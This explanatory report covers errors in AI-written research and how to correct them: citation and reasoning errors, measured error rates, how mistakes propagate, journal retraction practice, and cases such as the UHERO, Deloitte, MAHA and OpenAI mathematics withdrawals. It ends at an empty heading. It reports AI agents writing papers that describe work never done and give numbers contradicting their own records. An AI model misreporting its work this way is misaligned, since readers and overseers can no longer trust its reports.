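# Correcting and Retracting Errors in AI-Generated Research

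## What goes wrong in AI-written reports, and how an error spreads

An AI-written report is a long document of factual or technical claims written mostly by an AI system. It might be a literature review, a policy study, a scientific paper or a mathematical manuscript. Two kinds of system produce these reports. Deep research tools, offered by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and others, search the web to answer a question and return a report with links to its sources. Autonomous research systems, often called AI scientists, start from a dataset or a research direction, run their own analyses and write up the results. One example is Edison Scientific's Kosmos, which reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code in a run of up to 12 hours, according to Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues in *Kosmos* (2025).

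Errors in an AI-written report occur in individual claims, though people tend to judge the report as a whole. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself, and a long report contains dozens or hundreds of them.

### Four kinds of error

A language model can cite a publication that does not exist. The invented source usually looks right because the model has recombined pieces of real ones. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined the bibliographies of 50 recent survey papers on language models. One of them cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with a made-up list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. The preprint number is correct, so a program that looked up only the number would have confirmed the citation.

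In other cases the source is real but does not support the claim. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol whether anyone had studied using a language model to predict which personal information someone will share in a conversation, given a handful of that person's past decisions. The model's answer was that this had been substantially studied, and it cited a paper on simulating users' privacy decisions. That paper tested other privacy settings and used much more of each user's history. When Zyskind had the model check the full text separately, it also found that the paper differed in several key parts.

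A report can also cite everything correctly and still make a reasoning error. One Kosmos report, on how cooling protects the brains of mice, found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and presented this difference as a mechanism for adapting to cold. The expert who checked this inference rejected it, partly because control mice had an intermediate level, 30.6%, and did not differ from either group. Such errors can be hard to find. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes AI-written proofs with a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, where readers easily miss it.

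Finally, a report may cite a real paper, describe it accurately and reason soundly from it, but miss that the journal has retracted it. AI search tools sometimes draw on retracted papers. For example, a report that relied on Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010, would be unsound even if it summarized the paper accurately.

No single check catches all of these errors. A database lookup exposes some invented sources, though İlter's automated first pass flagged only five of the 13 eventually found. Someone has to open a source to see whether it supports a claim, redo a reasoning step to test it, and look up a paper's current status to find out whether it has been retracted.

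### How often claims fail

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how well the sources in deep research reports support the sentences that cite them. They gave 130 research questions to 14 language models with web search and had them write reports with links. A program split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its links and fetched the linked pages. It then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A language model judged topic and support, and the team calibrated the model's verdicts on support by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

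For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The pages supported fewer of the sentences that cited them, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. All these models now have successors, so the exact percentages are dated.

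These rates also don't measure how many sentences were false, because a sentence failed the test if the page contradicted it or did not mention the matter, or if the judge was unsure. The program also attached a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it may have tested some sentences against a source that was not intended to support them.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) comes closer to counting false statements. Its team collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial deep research tools between August and November 2025. An AI fact-checker picked out the checkable statements, searched the web for its own evidence, and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. Depending on the tool, the average report had 25 to 87 checkable statements. Of these, 59 to 82% were right and 4 to 15% were wrong, or two to nine wrong statements per report. The checker found too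 little evidence to judge the rest. It agreed with human experts on only 73% of 80 statements, although a second look at 20 of the disagreements favoured the checker in 70% of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which mainly studies whether cited links exist, quotes a similar result from another test, DRACO, where the best system reached 68% factual accuracy.

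Mitchener and colleagues drew 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to verify them without seeing the code or papers that the system had cited. The scientists upheld 79.4% of the statements. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for those from the literature, and 57.9% for interpretations of results, which readers are most likely to take away. In one failed data analysis, Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which turned a weak correlation into a strong one. A typical Kosmos report has three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, so at the overall rate it would contain 15 to 21 wrong claims.

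That evaluation came largely from the company that makes Kosmos, and three reports are a small sample. An outside test in radiation biology, *When AI Does Science* (2025), followed up three of the system's hypotheses and also got mixed results. One hypothesis pointed to a gene that held up under statistical testing. Another proposed a 12-gene signature, but many other sets of genes performed about as well.

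The worst results are for complete scientific papers. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 unpublished research directions, mostly from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Each agent wrote a follow-up paper on every direction. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Six of the nine agents had no paper pass, while GPT-6-Astra had 11 of its 15 pass. A paper failed if it failed any one item on the check, and GPT-6-Astra was also the judge.

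In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values in the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. They also had a model from another company grade 30 of the papers under the same rules, and it passed twice as many as the original judge did.

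The rate can be far lower when the task is easier. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *ScientistCrew*, had two people audit five AI-written papers, two from a system with built-in checks and three from a single agent. Most of the papers reported small studies whose results were already on file. The auditors found one wrong number in 618. Counting citations, references and general claims as well, they found seven errors in 957 items, or 0.7%. Most were overstatements, such as a sentence about "linear classifiers" in a paper that had tested only one. Each of the five papers still had at least one error. On the two studies that both systems wrote up, each system averaged 1.5 errors per paper. The built-in checks therefore made no visible difference to the total, though four papers are too few for a firm comparison.

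Rates of invented sources vary the most. *ScientistOne* (2026), which promotes its own research system, audited 75 papers from autonomous systems and found that up to 21% of the references in rival systems' output were invented. İlter found 13 invented references among 9,012 in the survey papers, or 0.14%. The gap makes sense if human authors remove many invented references before they submit.

### The arithmetic of 200 claims

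Suppose a report makes 200 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and whether one is wrong doesn't affect the others. The expected number of wrong claims is 200 × 0.05 = 10. The chance that every claim is right is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500.

| Chance that each claim is right | Expected wrong claims in 200 | Chance that none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | practically zero |
| 95% | 10 | 0.00004 |
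| 99% | 2 | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The claims in a report of this length would each need to be right about 99.65% of the time for the report to have a 50% chance of containing no errors.

The 95% figure is realistic, even for claims that have passed an automatic check. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions from European heart guidelines and checks its answers with an automatic verifier. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted and found 95 correct. The sample over-represented claims that a second AI judge had disputed, so the estimated error rate for all accepted claims was lower, at 3.2%. At that rate, a 200-claim report would still contain about six wrong claims on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about one in 670.

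The weak assumption is that claims fail independently. Reports contain dependent claims, whose support includes another claim, and these can fail together. Suppose the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 95% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. The expected number of wrong claims is still ten, but the chance of a report with no errors rises to 36%. Errors cluster in practice too. Of the 13 invented references İlter found in the 50 survey papers, 11 were in just two papers. So more reports are free of errors than the simple calculation implies, and those with errors have more of them.

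Even with that allowance, a rule of "one error, so retract" is hard to apply to long reports. A publisher who followed it would retract most of them, and readers would learn very little from a retraction notice. They couldn't tell whether the report's main finding was false or it had a slip like those in the cardiology study, where two answers gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The rule would also penalise length. At 95% accuracy, a report of 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a lab could split one long document into short reports and several in ten would escape retraction, though no errors had been removed. The outcome would also depend on how closely someone checked, as the two judges of the same 30 papers show. Ten errors in a report of 200 claims still matter, because a reader who knows that about ten claims are wrong, but not which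 ten, has some reason to doubt every one.

### How an error spreads

Some errors spread before the report is finished. Deep research systems often divide the work among AI agents. One searches, another turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces mistakes through three open-source systems to find where they began. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that writes the notes made a mistake in 71% of its sampled sentences, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, at the last stage of writing. Most of these were missing or incomplete citations, and about 31% were hallucinations, meaning statements that nothing in the agent's input supported.

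A reader who clicks on a citation usually reaches a page on the right topic, and so gets no warning that the page doesn't support the sentence citing it. A misdescribed source can then change what the reader decides. Zyskind tested this by having other AI models play readers who had to advise a researcher on whether to pursue a question. All the questions were open. When an answer didn't say so plainly, usually because it made earlier work sound as if it had answered much of the question, 84% of the simulated readers recommended that the researcher explain what was new, compared with 23% when the answer was plain. People may react differently, but the experiment shows how an error can have an effect without anyone repeating it.

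Errors spread when people write later documents that cite or build on a flawed one. Invented references are the easiest errors to follow, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and counted those with titles that matched no known work. To account for ordinary typing and indexing errors, they subtracted the rate from before language models came into wide use. They estimated that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. About 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators of arXiv, a large server for preprints (papers that authors post before any journal accepts them). In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal version.

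The problem has grown quickly in medicine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Both audits count errors that enter the literature and survive review. It is harder to measure how often later authors copy a false claim from an earlier paper, though survey papers probably help such claims spread, since other authors reuse their reference lists.

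AI systems pick up errors by two further routes. One is retrieval, in which an AI tool looks up documents when asked a question and writes its answer from them. A single document can change the answer. Zyskind gave models an open question with four related papers, then replaced only the closest paper with one that merely shared the topic. The share of answers that hedged about whether the question was open fell from 61% to 33%. A false claim in a retrieved report could presumably shift an answer too.

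The other route is training. A language model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers set by training, and can answer from them without looking anything up. In the same experiment, taking away the closest paper reduced hedging by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the paper from training, but by only 14 points when it did. The papers were sound, so the experiment shows how information in general persists, not errors specifically. Still, it suggests that removing a flawed report from the web would not affect what a trained model had already learned from it.

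### Ways to mark an error

Publishing has four main ways to mark an error in public:

- A correction is a public change to part of a document that leaves the rest standing.
- An expression of concern is a notice that a document may be unreliable, which a journal issues while it examines the matter.
- A retraction is a publisher's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a document's findings. The document itself usually stays readable.
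- A withdrawal takes back a document that no journal has formally published, such as a preprint or a report from a lab or institute.

Journals developed most of this vocabulary for papers they had reviewed and published. AI-written reports often appear on a company's website or a preprint server, where it is less clear which term applies. İlter's audit is an example. Its first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown, İlter found that the audit program had garbled identifiers while reading PDF files and had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. The second version, from November 2026, gives the rate of invented references as 0.14%, lists the mistakes and replaces the first. It is a correction in form, but it overturns the main finding, and a journal might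 well have retracted the paper for that.

People who agree that an AI-written report contains an error still disagree about what should follow. Some think the publisher should withdraw the whole document, because a proven error undermines trust in everything else the same process produced. Others think the publisher should correct or withdraw the false claim and any claims that depend on it, and leave the rest in use. A third group thinks labs should focus on checking claims before release, because a later notice will miss many of the people and systems that have already taken in the error.

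## The case for withdrawing the whole document

When a publisher withdraws a flawed report, it tells every reader not to rely on the document. Readers don't have to work out which of, say, 200 claims are wrong, or which others depend on those. Search tools can also handle withdrawals easily, because they need to store only whether each document has been withdrawn. And since somebody has to issue the withdrawal, an author, editor or organisation must publicly answer for the report.

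Finding one false claim also raises the number of errors a reader should expect among the claims nobody has checked. Suppose nine in ten of a lab's reports are careful, with 1% of their claims wrong, and one in ten is careless, with 20% wrong. A reader who opens a 200-claim report of unknown kind should expect about six errors. If the reader checks one claim at random and finds it false, the chance that the report is careless rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 69%. The reader should now expect about 28 errors among the other 199 claims, and correcting the one false claim would fix none of them.

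The argument is weaker if reports have similar error rates. If they all had the same error rate and errors were independent, a reader would learn nothing about the rest of a report from one false claim. The argument also depends on how thoroughly people have checked the report. If fifty experts go through it line by line and find only one error, that is a good sign about the rest. But errors do cluster in practice, as the invented references in İlter's audit did.

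### How a journal retracts an article

Many journal editors follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation that advises editors and publishers. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) say that an editor should retract an article if its content or data are so seriously flawed that readers cannot rely on its findings and conclusions. One wrong claim falls well short of this threshold, and an article with a misprinted number but sound findings would normally get a correction. The cause of the flaws may be honest error, a naive mistake or misconduct, and the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors.

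COPE revised its retraction guidelines in September 2025, mainly because of problems with peer review such as paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or worthless papers. Some of the new grounds for retraction also fit AI-written work. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should retract an article if they cannot verify who wrote it or seriously doubt that anyone is accountable for the research. They should also retract for misrepresentation, which includes undisclosed use of AI. None of these grounds requires a false claim, so an editor could retract an accurate article because its authors hid their use of AI.

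Paper mills also led COPE to write rules for retracting articles in batches. An editor who retracts a batch should state in the notices that the journal found systematic manipulation. Because some authors in the batch may have had no part in it, the editor should offer them a fresh review before the notices appear. A lab that discovered a fault in the system behind hundreds of its reports could likewise recheck individual reports before withdrawing them.

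The editor makes the final decision on withdrawal, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. COPE wants to keep the publisher's business interests out of that decision. A lab that publishes its own AI-written reports usually has no such editor, so the people who decide whether to withdraw a report are often the ones a withdrawal would embarrass.

An editor should publish the retraction as soon as the flaw is clear, without waiting for uncooperative authors or for a university to finish its investigation. If the decision is likely to take several months, the editor should warn readers with an expression of concern. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose investigations have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that this advice is too vague. He thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision, but now it can take many months. Fear of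 lawsuits can also slow editors, though authors usually have no grounds to sue over a retraction that follows a proper investigation, according to JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*.

The retraction notice is a separate publication and should be free to read. It should explain what was wrong and refer to any relevant outside investigation. With permission, it may also name the person who raised the problem. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complains that some notices state only that the journal has retracted the paper.

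A retracted article normally stays online, marked as retracted. Readers who find it in a reference list can then see what it claimed and why it failed, and authors who relied on it can check which parts of their own work it affects. Editors take down the text only in rare cases, such as a court order, a missing licence or a risk to someone's privacy or to public health. Even then, under NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), the publisher should keep a "tombstone" page with the title and authors, and explain the removal in a separate public notice.

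An editor can also retract an article and publish a corrected version in its place, a practice called retraction with replacement or retraction and republication. The journals of SBMU, a medical university in Iran, consider it when the error seems unintentional, the underlying science appears valid and the new version passes further review. They then show the extent of the changes in an appendix.

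Journal editors could once issue a partial retraction, which withdrew some of an article and left the rest in place. COPE abandoned this option because readers found it hard to tell what status the article had and which parts they could still use. This is the best evidence from publishing for withdrawing a whole document rather than part of it. However, it comes from ordinary articles, in which nobody had numbered the claims or recorded how they depended on each other.

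### The Retraction Watch Database and its gaps

Retraction reduces later citations of a paper but does not end them, so authors and search tools need a list of retracted papers to check against. The best known is the Retraction Watch Database, which staff at the news site Retraction Watch compile by hand. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of scholarly articles, distributes it.

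In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) counted 62,735 retracted papers in the 30 October 2026 copy of the data. The copy had 73,519 records, but some were corrections or expressions of concern, and some papers had more than one record. Retractions have grown quickly and unevenly. Journals issued first retraction notices for 13,210 papers in 2023. About half of these (6,782) were for reasons connected with paper mills, compared with 246 in 2020.

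Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, does not call its database comprehensive. He told MIT Technology Review (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025) that accuracy requires manual work and that a complete list would take more resources than anyone has. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, marks as retracted 88.8% of the retracted papers in the database that have a PubMed identifier, so a tool that relied on PubMed's marks alone would miss about one in nine of them. The Retraction Watch database gives the date of each retraction notice but not the date when staff added it, so users can't tell how long a retraction took to appear there.

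Automatic checks face a more basic difficulty because publishers mark retractions in different ways. Caitlin Bakker, a specialist in research discovery tools at the University of Regina, told MIT Technology Review that publishers use labels such as "correction", "erratum", "expression of concern" and "retracted" for many different reasons. A program that searches titles for "retracted" will miss an article whose publisher put the notice on another page, and may wrongly flag a dental paper about retracted teeth. Some publishers have given the notice and the article the same DOI, so a program cannot tell them apart. Others have deleted the article's database record when they should have updated it, so a program finds no sign of a retraction.

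Coverage is likely to be worse for AI-written reports. Mohasel Arjomandi matched retractions to papers by DOI or PubMed number, and a report on a company's or institute's website often has neither. Tools that match identifiers could therefore miss a withdrawal even if the lab announced it prominently.

### What NISO asks publishers to do

In June 2024, the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, approved a recommended practice, known as CREC, for making retractions visible to people and to software. CREC does not cover when to retract, and publishers follow it voluntarily.

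The most visible change is to the title. The publisher adds "RETRACTED:" to the front, using capitals and a colon to distinguish the label from an ordinary use of the word, as in a title about retracted teeth. If the article isn't in English, the publisher adds both the English word and its equivalent in the article's language. The publisher also watermarks the PDF and puts the retraction date on the first page and at the top of every page, so that saved or emailed copies still carry the warning. If a site offers a ready-made citation, that should include the word too.

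The notice needs its own web address and, if the publisher uses DOIs, its own DOI. The article and the notice should link to each other, ideally at the top of the page.

The same facts go into the metadata, the structured information about a document that databases and search tools read. NISO lists 23 items for the retracted article and 20 for the notice. It treats the title, the publisher, the date of publication and the link between article and notice as essential. It only recommends including the reason for the retraction, because a publisher may not be legally free to give it. NISO warns that people and machines may wrongly take a missing reason to mean there was no such concern.

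The publisher then sends the update to the databases and archives that received the original. It should also consider telling preprint servers, the authors' institutions and funders, and whoever reported the problem. If the document is replaced, the replacement gets either a new DOI or a new version of the original DOI, and search tools should show it ahead of the retracted document.

CREC supports the case for withdrawal mainly because it does not cover corrections, although NISO notes that CREC's minimum metadata may be useful for them. Even for an expression of concern, publishers do not usually change the title or watermark the PDF. CREC therefore gives a whole-document retraction an agreed, machine-readable signal but provides nothing comparable for a correction to one paragraph. A lab could adopt most of these retraction practices for its own reports with little effort, since it does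 not need a journal to add a word to the title, a dated banner and a stable link to a notice.

### Three reports with AI-generated errors

In three recent cases, publishers outside the journal system handled errors in reports that people wrote, or appear to have written, with AI. Only one publisher withdrew the document.

On 29 June 2026, the University of Hawaiʻi Economic Research Organization (UHERO) posted a report on the state's electricity supply. Michael Roberts, an economist at the university, and Ethan Hartley, a doctoral student, argued that the island of Oʻahu needs no new fuel-burning power plants and that large solar farms would be cheaper. The state's governor, who supports a gas plant proposed by the Japanese company JERA, called the report "baloney".

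The local utility, Hawaiian Electric, found the first error. According to Civil Beat's *UH expert withdraws paper calling for more solar instead of power plants* (2026), Roberts had used the 2018 price of power from large solar farms, 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, instead of the current 21 to 23 cents. He published a correction, thanked the utility and said that the error did not affect the overall findings.

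The correction contained a worse mistake. Roberts wrote that contract prices for solar power with storage on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. An AI assistant had wrongly summarised a Berkeley Lab study. "I leaned on the AI assistant and did not check ..." he says in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026). He then audited the whole report and found more errors, including one that inflated the cost of JERA's project.

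Roberts withdrew the report on 7 July, eight days after publication. The university announced the withdrawal the same day, and he then issued a public statement setting out the errors and acknowledging that some had made the case against the gas plant look stronger than it was. He called the withdrawal temporary, promised a revised edition and reclassified the report as a working paper.

A named person withdrew the report, which UHERO had published, but it was less clear who was responsible for it. The University of Hawaiʻi's *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026) attributes the findings in any UHERO publication to its authors, not to UHERO or the university. UHERO's director, Carl Bonham, conceded that the organisation had not made this clear enough when it released the report. He also told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that relying on a faculty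 member's own care is not enough for much of UHERO's work.

The consultancy Deloitte replaced its report instead. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid it about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist, and the Australian Financial Review reported this in August. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

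In early October the department posted a new version. Deloitte had removed the false references and the quotation, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. According to a note in the new version, it replaced the July report and the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations.

Rudge told The Guardian that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. He argued in the Australian Financial Review that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation. This is the strongest argument for withdrawing the whole document, because repaired citations can't show that Deloitte had evidence for its claims when it made them. Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, a journal could also have retracted the July version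 simply because Deloitte had not disclosed its use of AI.

The third case is the "MAHA" ("Make America Healthy Again") report on chronic disease in children, which a US presidential commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published in May 2025. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the works it cited did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who was listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some of the reference links contained markers that OpenAI's software leaves behind, though officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

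The White House put a corrected file on its website the same day NOTUS published its story. Officials told reporters that they had fixed minor citation and formatting errors and that the substance was unchanged. They did not withdraw the report or attach a notice of the changes to it.

For anyone who had not followed the news, that amounted to a silent replacement, in which a publisher swaps the file without telling readers. Someone who downloaded the first version has no reason to check for a newer one. A later author may cite the report for a sentence that is no longer in it, and a critic who quotes the original may appear to have made the quotation up. A search tool that saved the first version can't detect that it is out of date.

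An open replacement can be simple. The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office's *Alternative Fuels, Repowering and Energy Transition Study Updated* corrects a spreadsheet error that did not involve AI. A misplaced parenthesis had made a formula use gas prices instead of oil prices, so the study underestimated how much a switch to gas would save on fuel. The office published a short list of revisions that explained the mistake and its effect, and confirmed that it had not changed the study's initial assumptions.

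### What happens to the sound claims

The main objection to withdrawal is that it removes true claims along with false ones. At 95% accuracy, a report of 200 claims contains about 190 correct ones. The UHERO report covered solar power, geothermal energy and the JERA proposal. The errors that Roberts described concerned solar prices and the cost of the gas plant, but the withdrawal also removed the geothermal section.

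But when many claims depend on a few inputs, it can be hard to tell which are sound. The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office's *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report on Hawaiʻi's Electricity Future* quotes the report's own estimates that Oʻahu's power system would cost $24.7 billion from 2027 to 2050 at baseline prices, and $28.8 billion if solar and batteries cost 70% more. Current solar contracts cost about twice as much as the 2018 ones. A reader who learned only that the quoted price was out of date would have needed the report's model to work out how much the conclusions would change. Roberts still expects solar to be cheapest, and he may be right, but he was also confident about the findings when he issued the first correction.

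Supporters of withdrawal answer the objection by pointing to retraction and replacement, which republishes the sound claims after someone has checked them. *The New England Journal of Medicine* did this in 2018 with PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, after the researchers discovered that some sites had not assigned participants to diets at random. The journal retracted the 2013 paper and published a new analysis at the same time, so readers lost almost nothing. The main result was much the same, though the researchers worded it more cautiously.

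The reply is weaker when the replacement comes later, as with UHERO, because readers have no current version in the meantime. Rewriting can also introduce new errors. An AI system can produce a new report in hours, but if it writes 200 new claims at 95% accuracy, the replacement will also have about ten errors. Roberts's first correction shows on a small scale how a hurried repair can make things worse. A publisher can limit this risk by leaving the unaffected text alone and showing every change, as SBMU's journals do, so that reviewers know where to look.

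Withdrawal can also make it harder to tell a mistake from a disagreement. Much of the State Energy Office's criticism of the UHERO report was about judgement. The office doubted, for instance, that Oʻahu could realistically put solar farms on 31,500 acres, and it thought the authors had not tested the grid against long spells of cloudy weather. Those disputes would have remained even if every price had been right. Yet the governor's office welcomed the withdrawal as recognition of the report's "flaws and bias". An author who expects opponents to treat a retraction as a punishment has a reason to prefer replacing the document quietly, even though COPE says that retraction is not a punishment.

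COPE's threshold helps with long reports because it calls for retraction only when readers can no longer rely on the findings. But somebody must then decide whether an error affects the findings, and withdrawal was supposed to spare readers that kind of judgement. The publisher is often better placed to decide because it has the data and the working files, but it also has an interest in the outcome. Roberts, Deloitte and the White House each said at first that the errors did not affect the conclusions, and only Roberts later audited the whole document and changed position. No independent editor made the decision in any of the three cases.

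## The case for correcting single claims and whatever rests on them

An error in a long report leaves most of its claims unaffected. Suppose that 10 of a report's 200 claims are wrong and 20 others depend on them. Then 30 claims need attention and 170 can stay in use. People who favour claim-level correction want the publisher to mark, change or withdraw those 30, explain why in public, and leave the rest alone.

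Each claim would have its own status, which a reader or a program could look up. Supporters hope this would avoid the confusion that led COPE to abandon partial retraction. It would also help people who rely on only part of a report. For example, an energy planner who had used the geothermal section of the UHERO report needed to know whether the wrong solar prices affected it, but couldn't tell from the withdrawal of the whole report.

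This approach can still require withdrawing a whole document if every conclusion depends on the false claim. In PREDIMED, the faulty assignment of participants affected the main result, so the journal had good reason to replace the paper. A misprinted date in the same paper would have affected nothing else.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It put the manuscripts on GitHub, which keeps every past version of a file, and consulted an advisory group of mathematicians before setting rules for revising and citing them.

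The subjects varied widely. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science alone, grouped into 40 families. One family is about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Another gives a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The catalogue marks the families that have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

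OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had taken a sign to be +1 when it should have been −1. One wrong sign can invalidate a mathematical argument because such arguments often need two terms to cancel, and 1 + (−1) is 0 while 1 + 1 is 2. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed, so those failed as well.

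One of the three, dated 18 September, was titled "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds". Weil classes are a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in geometry. OpenAI gave each withdrawn manuscript a notice explaining the gap in the proof, and left the old versions available.

The notices did not call the theorems false. A gap in a proof leaves the theorem unsupported without showing that it is false, and someone may later prove it another way. A reader who had used one of the theorems should therefore treat it as unproved, which the word "retracted" alone would not have made clear.

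OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, it described the changes as "proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies", and one correction to an outdated citation. If OpenAI repairs a proof but the theorem stays the same, a mathematician who has used the theorem needn't change anything. But if OpenAI corrects the theorem's statement or adds a condition to it, everyone who has used the theorem needs to check that their own argument still works.

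*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports a similar policy at OpenAI. A spokesperson told reporters that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't repair it. OpenAI had already corrected its mathematics item by item in February 2026, when it published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level problems chosen by experts. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI accepted that one attempt it had been confident about was wrong. It still thought at least five of the others were probably correct, specialists were reviewing several more, and nobody suggested that it take down all ten.

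The October withdrawals can support either side. OpenAI withdrew three whole manuscripts, which is document-level correction. But a mathematics paper is usually written to prove one main theorem, so when the proof fails there is often little left to keep. OpenAI also left 719 of the 722 manuscripts in place. Withdrawing the entire release because of a sign error in geometry would have removed the unrelated multiplication algorithm too.

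The three withdrawals and 14 revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. This figure reflects only about a day of public scrutiny, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error had spread to three manuscripts and suspected people would find more.

### How a program can keep track of reasons

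Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1970s. A reasoning program would draw conclusions from an assumption and later have to drop that assumption. Starting over was slow, and deleting only the assumption left the conclusions in place. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle of MIT described a program that recorded the reasons for every belief and used the record to decide which beliefs to drop.

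Doyle's system attaches one or more justifications to each belief. The usual kind of justification has two lists and is valid if the system currently accepts everything on the first list and nothing on the second. A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" if it has none.

The first list holds ordinary supports. The second allows for claims that hold by default. For example, it is reasonable to believe a research question is open as long as no study has answered it. If "a study has answered this question" is on the second list, the system drops the belief as soon as it accepts that such a study exists.

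When a justification changes, the system finds the beliefs whose current support leads back to the change. It clears their status, then rechecks them and accepts those for which it can still find a valid justification. It doesn't touch any other beliefs, so tracing a small error can take little work, even in a very large collection.

Setting the old statuses aside also prevents circular support. Suppose a report's summary says a drug works and cites chapter 3, which says the same and cites both the summary and a clinical trial. If the trial turns out to be worthless, the two passages still seem to support each other. Doyle's system accepts a claim only if its chain of reasons doesn't lead back to the claim itself, so it no longer accepts either passage.

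The system marks a belief "out" when it has no valid reason left to accept it. It doesn't check whether the belief is true, and Doyle later preferred the term "reason maintenance" to "truth maintenance". The system keeps the beliefs it has dropped, along with their justifications, so that it can restore them if they regain support. OpenAI handled its three theorems in much the same way when it withdrew the proofs, left the theorems open and kept the old files.

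### An example with eight claims

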